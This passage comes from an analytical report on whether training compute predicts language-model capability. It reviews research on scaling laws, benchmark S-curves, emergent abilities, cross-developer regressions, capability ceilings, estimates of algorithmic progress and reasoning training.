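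Such overtraining weakens the link between compute and loss across developers, but not within one recipe. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. When they plotted the part of the loss above the floor E against compute on logarithmic axes, each ratio of tokens to parameters gave a straight line, and the lines were parallel. So ten times as much compute reduced this part of the loss by the same proportion at every ratio, but the loss at a given amount of compute depended on the ratio. The team used small runs to accurately predict the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much compute.

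Compute tracks loss closely for a developer that keeps using the same kind of data and the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, and less closely for an outsider comparing two companies' models. Losses from different companies may not be comparable, because they depend on the test text and how the software divides it into tokens.

### From loss to scores

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Most benchmark questions are of medium difficulty, with fewer at either extreme. A weak model can answer almost none of them, so a small improvement hardly changes its score. Once a model is strong enough to answer some of the medium questions, the same improvement lets it answer many more. The curve flattens at the top, where only the hardest questions and the faulty ones remain. On multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score expected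 from guessing rather than at zero.

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored no better than guessing on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Some scored worse because they handled the test's format incorrectly. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the rise was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. On both tests, newer models outscored older ones trained with the same compute. The trends exclude many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

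A forecaster with data only from the flat lower part of the curve can't tell how soon the steep part will begin. Extending the steep part in a straight line eventually gives a predicted score above 100%.

Prediction therefore often takes two steps. Gadre and colleagues first estimated loss from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, then estimated the error rate on benchmarks from the loss:

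error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the formula to small models. The fitted formula predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. The experiments used for the prediction took a twentieth of the larger model's training compute. Predictions for individual tasks were often poor.

### Averages and single tasks

Averages are easier to predict partly because random errors cancel out. If the score on each of 17 tasks differs from its trend by about 4 points, in unrelated directions, the average differs from its trend by only about 1 point (4 divided by the square root of 17). An error that affects every task, such as a mistaken compute figure, doesn't cancel.

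Averaging across tasks also smooths out sudden jumps. *EdgeBench* (2026) mathematically analyzes a related case, in which AI agents improve as they spend more time on a task. Many jagged curves combine into one smooth S-curve if the tasks reach their halfway points at similar times. The average gives little information about when performance on any particular task will improve.

Gadre and colleagues' 17 tasks were also unusually favourable. They started with 46 and kept those on which at least one small model (154 million parameters) scored 10 points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores worsened as loss fell, rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend.

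That 39% probably understates how predictable large models are. The largest model in Gadre and colleagues' experiments took less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and scores on hard tasks show no pattern when every model is close to guessing. Lourie and colleagues found an example themselves. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but did in another study with a wider range of losses.

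Their other findings would not disappear with larger models. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Which collection seemed to give better scores at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices.

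*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that multiple-choice scoring is part of the reason benchmark scores are hard to predict. The software marks only the option the model considers most probable. Suppose a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%, but also raises that of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%. Its loss on the right answer improves, yet it now gets the question wrong.

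Averaging the loss over all tokens also discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a neural network to predict a model's scores for the rest of a training run from its losses on individual tokens and its scores so far. Across 66 tasks, this method outperformed ordinary S-curve fits by 44% on average. Developers can use it during a run, but an outsider who knows only the FLOP count cannot.

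### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Scores are hardest to predict on tasks where models stay near zero up to some amount of compute and then improve sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* drew attention to this pattern in 2022. Its appendix lists 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. If sudden gains are common, a developer might cross a dangerous capability threshold without seeing warning signs in its smaller models.

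In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in benchmark scores come from the choice of scoring rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how a pass mark can produce them. If an underlying quantity rises smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed a fixed level, the recorded result jumps. Requiring a long answer to be entirely correct has a similar effect. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 80% to 95% raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from about 11% to 60%.

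| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability appeared at around 80%. A forecaster with the digit-by-digit results could have predicted it.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues compared abilities with loss instead of model size, and found that performance on some tasks began to improve only once loss fell below a certain point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, reports that this turning point remained when they used smooth scoring rules. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. Some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined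 also showed breakthroughs of this kind.

Lu and colleagues objected on different grounds, attributing the supposedly new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Even if they are right about where the abilities come from, scores could still rise suddenly. Part of the dispute is also about the meaning of "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers have used the term both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for any ability that developers did not explicitly train.

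The dispute now seems partly settled. Scoring rules account for many of the jumps, and better measurement makes those jumps predictable. Some turning points remain even with better measurement, and a forecaster who has only models from before such a point has little basis for predicting where it will occur. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the sudden improvement is real for its user, even if the progress behind it was gradual.

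### Compute across 809 models

The experiments above mostly hold the recipe fixed, which is not the position of someone comparing released models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing, and fitted this regression:

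ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which turns an S-curve into a straight line. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term captures lasting differences between them. The remainder is the part of each model's result that the other terms don't explain.

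The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a model's benchmark score from 5% to about 10%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer and period together explained about 21%, and the other 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

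Even models from the same company differed widely in how efficiently they turned compute into benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues ranked the major developers' models by this efficiency after accounting for compute, developer and period. The model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Given the estimated effect of compute on scores, that is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35% with the same compute.

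One reason for the scatter is that many of the 809 models are variants of one another. Outside developers often train open-weight models further, and Mertens and colleagues normally assigned these variants the compute of the original. Compute cannot explain differences between models that share the same figure.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This percentage measures something else. They took the best-scoring model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, added up the contributions of compute, period, developer and remainder to its score, and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77%. For the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, it was 88%. The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret:

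| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 |

The score rose less than it would have from compute alone. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, and this cancelled the gains from better methods.

The two results are compatible because they involve very different ranges of compute. GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, by Mertens and colleagues' figures, which is far larger than even a 41-fold difference in efficiency. Many pairs of the 809 models used similar amounts of compute, and in those pairs differences in efficiency decide which model scores higher.

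Compute's exact share of the increase at the frontier is uncertain because the compute figures are uncertain. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the increase.

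A second version of the analysis left out the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. This mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The analysis lists its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a count of all the parameters. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times less. At the same slope, compute would then account for only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B. A proper correction would require fitting the regression again, but the check supports the headline figure much less than it appears to.

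The data also end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked figures for inference compute. When those models were included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, although it remained the largest factor. The result therefore covers a period when developers improved their best models mainly through larger training runs, and it may not hold for 2026 models.

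### Typical models and ceilings

A regression of this kind estimates a typical model's score at a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of pre-training compute with the best available post-training. They used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models themselves.

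For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-curve through the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so only about 2% of models end up above the curve. The researchers avoided the single best score because it may be a fluke or the result of training on the test. For example, one variant of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, while the next best variant scored 36%.

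At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated ceilings were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the ceilings lasted. They divided the existing results into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics ceiling kept rising, and the instruction-following ceiling moved somewhat in the earliest comparison.

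Three of the four periods lasted only three months, so these comparisons alone are weak evidence of stability. The newly evaluated models, released up to March 2026, allow a longer test. The old ceilings still held for them on most tasks, and mathematics was again the main exception.

Including compute improves these predictions, though it is less clear by how much. A flat ceiling that ignored compute missed its target share by an average of 3.6 percentage points in the following period, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The S-curve did about 21% better on the penalty that Zhang and colleagues used for fitting, which also accounts for how far scores lie from the curve.

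Training compute was a more reliable predictor of the highest score a model could reach than of its score immediately after pre-training. At that stage, models trained with more compute often scored lower than models trained with less. Pre-trained models were already close to their highest attainable scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but they were far below them on mathematics and instruction-following, where results depended heavily on the developer's post-training.

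A ceiling and a typical score are useful for different purposes. Suppose that 100 models each took 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. The MMLU-Pro ceiling of 56% implies that about two of them will score higher, but a score of either 20% or 55% for the next model would be consistent with it. The ceiling therefore doesn't help a customer choose among the 100. It is much more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a skilled developer could get out of a given model, because a disappointing first version doesn't lower the ceiling.

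Zhang and colleagues describe the ceiling as a boundary for the models they observed, most of them open-weight, and acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise it. They had much less data on closed models, whose scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no such pattern on two mathematics tests.

A stable ceiling is largely compatible with Mertens and colleagues' finding that shared progress made models 7.5 times as efficient over their study, because of when that progress occurred. In their regression, essentially all of the gain had arrived by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. The last period showed no further improvement, though with a wide margin of error. Zhang and colleagues' first comparison begins with models released up to June 2024. The two studies draw much of their data from the same public leaderboard, so their agreement about the later months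 is not independent confirmation.

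## Algorithmic progress and the falling compute cost of a given ability

Premise 3 holds only if the compute needed for a given ability falls slowly or at a predictable rate. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, even when it comes from better data. Published estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. A forecaster who assumes a threefold fall each year when the true figure is tenfold will, after two years, overestimate the compute needed by a factor of about 11.

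### Effective compute

On a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis, models of different sizes built with the same method lie close to a rising straight line. A better method gives a new line, above and to the left of the old one. The vertical gap between the lines is the ability gained at the same compute, and the horizontal gap is the efficiency gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed for the same ability.

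Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, estimated how much ability models gain from more compute and from better methods. On their original ability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points on average. At fixed compute, better methods added about 0.30 points a year. With the old methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute to gain those 0.30 points, since 10^(0.30 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 5.9.

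Effective compute combines both sources of progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. After a sixfold gain, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much to match it. If the developer also uses five times as much actual compute, effective compute grows 30-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, which together give 10- to 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

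These calculations assume that the two lines are parallel, meaning that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

### Catching up with an old result

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Aaron Scher explains the distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a result that a model has already achieved. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates.

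Algorithmic progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods improve the most capable models. To measure it, researchers have to know how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the newest model. Usually nobody has trained a model that large with the old methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. A regulator estimating how soon many developers could match today's best model needs the catch-up rate, while someone forecasting the best model of 2028 needs the frontier rate.

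### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Using data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula in which parameters and training text become more productive every year. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3), as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most writers round to three. An earlier study of image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months.

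The sixfold estimate from the ability scale depends heavily on the slope of the line relating ability to compute. The Llama 1 and Llama 2 families gave central estimates of fivefold and fourfold a year. The line for Llama 3.1 was flatter, meaning that extra compute added less ability, so more of the observed progress had to come from better methods and the estimate rose to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the flatter line and trusted it less. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates from the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

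Scher measured catch-up between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each level was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher expected a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

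Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of both the 2024 study and the one based on the ability scale, shows how such extreme values arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Comparison with one inefficient model can produce a figure like this even if the best methods haven't improved.

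Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the ability-scale study, suspected that Scher's result was due to two such models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the point. Shah still thought the figures were too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use extra compute when answering. But Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and Shah's own forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold over the next year.

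In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Ho reviewed these estimates and guessed that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on the ability scale | 6-fold |
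| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho | All training, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The highest and lowest rows are compatible because catch-up includes post-training and copying from stronger models, both of which became more important after the 2024 study's data ended. The row with 60 is the wrong one for forecasting the next frontier model.

### Why a regression struggles to separate compute from methods

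The estimates also share the weakness of Costa's data: compute and methods improved together, so a regression cannot easily separate them. Economists call this an identification problem. Suppose the best score on some scale rises 10 points a year while compute rises tenfold. The following explanations fit that record equally well:

| Points from ten times the compute | Points from a year of better methods | Implied efficiency gain per year |
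|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 7 | 215-fold |

The last column is 10 raised to the ratio of the methods' points to the compute's points, so a small change in the split has a very large effect. To reduce this sensitivity, Ho and colleagues used Llama families, whose models differ in compute but share a recipe. This removes much of the problem, but the result then depends on a few models from one company.

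Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a further objection to the 2024 study. Its formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but according to Mertens and colleagues, developers differ by up to 61-fold in compute efficiency. Developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The regression doesn't include the quality of the methods, so it attributes the effects of better or worse methods to the size of the run.

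The resulting error can be in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes part of their success to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If good methods let developers succeed with smaller training runs, the regression overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. A true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

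Whitfill also made a rough check of the 2024 study. The study estimated an exponent of about 0.04 for the relationship between loss and the amount of training text, but in controlled experiments the exponent is about 0.37. The study divides a yearly improvement by this exponent to get its growth rate, so the rate could be nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to a gain of 13% a year.

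That figure is probably much too low. Whitfill describes it as a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Comparisons that need no regression also suggest a higher figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, and Anson Ho calculates that the improvement of OpenAI's models on that test implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

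### Better text or better recipes

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by choosing the methods and the compute independently. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) did this by training models on combinations of publicly known model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest combination paired GPT-2's recipe with about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The newest paired the recipe of the open model OLMo-2 with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers had trained a classifier to select useful text. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

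Better training text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better training recipes by a factor of 3.7. Measured directly, the newest combination of the two was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, an improvement of 1.57-fold a year over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44 times. Combining the reported benefits of individual inventions in this way can therefore greatly overstate their total effect.

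Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from data, while noting that changes to architecture and training algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. Anson Ho found the argument persuasive, partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look too similar for new algorithms alone to explain a large gain. The two models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

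Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that the 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. On these figures, they reduce it 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result.

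Both comparisons involve small models, and the benefit of careful data selection may shrink as models grow. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but hurt once runs used enough compute. However, Patel and Han did not test text written by paid experts or by other models, which leading developers spend heavily on. Data could therefore contribute less or more at the frontier than in their experiment.

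### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can also test the assumption of parallel lines. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from the 2024 study's total, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the inventions responsible.

They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the gain from adopting the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete set of changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement at this scale, far below 22,000-fold.

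The researchers then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared modern Transformers, Transformers with older components, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and were the usual choice before the Transformer appeared in 2017. In each group, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell along a power law, with an exponent of 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for the older style and 0.067 for LSTMs. On logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, the newer components moved the line sideways without changing its slope much, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers made it steeper.

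A steeper line means that the saving grows with the size of the run. The fitted curves imply roughly the following:

| Training compute of an LSTM, in FLOP | Compute a Transformer needs for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 49-fold |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 180-fold |
| 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 650-fold |

The Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. But training the largest LSTM in the experiments took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row after the first is an extrapolation.

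Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023 according to a long-run trend. At that level, they estimated that replacing LSTMs with Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute between model size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised, gave another 3.7-fold gain. This gain also grows with scale, because the older advice wastes more compute in larger runs. The other improvements they counted, including mixture-of-experts designs, gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. The product of these gains is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

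The switch to Transformers and the correction of the training advice account for 88% of that total. The percentage compares logarithms because the gains multiply: log(352 × 3.7) is 3.1, and log(3,360) is 3.5. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 study's, but it excludes gains from better text. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data would more than account for the difference, although they measured it on benchmarks and over different years.

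An extrapolation across five orders of magnitude is sensitive to the exponents used. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Few people have looked for better settings for large LSTMs, and finding them could also narrow the gap. The 3.7-fold gain assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice, but whether they did is unknown for many models. It also relies on Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and would be about 2.4-fold with the corrected ones.

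The main finding holds despite these uncertainties. In every variation of the exponents tested, the two changes made up most of the gain. The difference in slope is also clear within the range of the experiments, where the power laws fit the data closely.

### Why a single multiplier fails

If the lines for older and newer methods are not parallel, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. By the fitted curves, a Transformer is 14 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 650 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who applied the smaller figure at the larger scale would underestimate the gain almost 50-fold.

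The rate of progress then depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly gain over Transformers is zero. Forethought points out that other studies found that mixture-of-experts designs have a larger advantage, which grows with compute. The zero is therefore probably too low, but the rate would still depend on the reference.

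Byrnes describes how this can look like algorithmic progress when there is none. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, a comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold gain in efficiency over those seven years, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. Byrnes estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

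The published rates therefore mix new inventions with the growing benefit of old ones. Forethought separated the two using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which had higher totals. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew historically, but only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers.

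Company figures for efficiency gains can also include better use of hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, chip utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an outsider's estimate of training compute already includes the extra operations, so multiplying the two figures would count them twice.

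### How much the dependence on scale matters

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that the usual formula is wrong. It treats capability as methods multiplied by training compute, C = A × T. They offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better methods help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, though the usual formula would wrongly predict another tenfold gain. Better methods would then help only after developers had more compute.

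Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason not to expect such a ceiling. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as many university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested this idea at the frontier, but Patel and Han's finding that public methods still improved 1.57-fold a year at 10¹⁹ FLOP modestly supports it.

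Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small in the figures that AI companies probably use. Davidson bases this on a guess that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with methods from a decade earlier. Davidson is writing about whether AI systems that improve AI methods could speed up progress without more hardware, but the argument applies to any estimate of efficiency.

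Davidson describes a hypothetical company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute would be 2.5-fold.

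The reply works for a single year. It is weaker for a long forecast, because the same overstatement repeated each year for ten years would compound to about 18-fold. It also does not fix the public estimates, which often compare models many years apart. But it shows that scale-dependence alone is no reason to expect progress to stop as soon as compute stops growing.

### Drift in the value of a FLOP

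On one reading of this evidence, training compute is a drifting measure of capability, because better methods get more ability from the same compute each year. On the other, much of the apparent progress in methods was a delayed effect of more compute, which would make compute more important than the usual estimates imply. The two readings give nearly the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace, since the extrapolated trend already contains both effects. If compute growth slows, methods keep improving at their old rate under the first reading, but under the second their contribution slows too, because their benefit depends on scale.

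Recent gains in ability are hard to explain by scale alone. Anson Ho notes that abilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely reason. Anthropic's disclosure is further evidence, since some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute than Grok-3 had used in early 2025. Old algorithms working better at larger scale cannot explain these gains, because scale did not increase, so the data, the algorithms or the post-training must have improved.

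A fixed compute threshold is affected on either reading, because it concerns what developers can do with a given amount of compute in later years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds. The time until 10²⁵ FLOP buys what 10²⁶ FLOP buys today depends on the rate:

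| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for a tenfold fall in compute |
|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The slower rows become more plausible if efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than the usual threefold estimate suggests. However, a cap only limits future training runs. Followers can catch up with existing models faster because they can learn from those models directly.

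For premise 3, the evidence supports the claim that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year at the frontier, but it doesn't establish the rate precisely enough for long-range forecasts. Compute figures from the same year are therefore much safer to compare than figures from different years. Davidson proposes that developers train a model with their current recipe and the previous year's compute, then publish the result, which would narrow the uncertainty considerably. They already have the older models for comparison, and the run would cost less than their latest one.

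## Reasoning training and longer thinking at the time of use

Two models from the same year can still be hard to compare by training compute if their developers spent it on different kinds of training. Premise 4 assumes that the final training run contains most of the compute that shapes ability. Reasoning training has made that assumption less reliable since late 2024, because a small part of the run can produce a large part of the ability. Training compute also excludes the extra compute that a reasoning model uses for each answer.

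### How reasoning training works

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in unusual detail how it made R1-Zero from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. The company gave the model problems with known answers and told it to write out its reasoning before a final answer. A program rewarded the model for a correct answer and for keeping to the format, but not for the content of its reasoning. This training used no worked solutions written by humans.

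In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times and the software compares the attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The software raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong attempts, by amounts that depend on these differences. If all 16 attempts fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that can already solve some of the problems occasionally.

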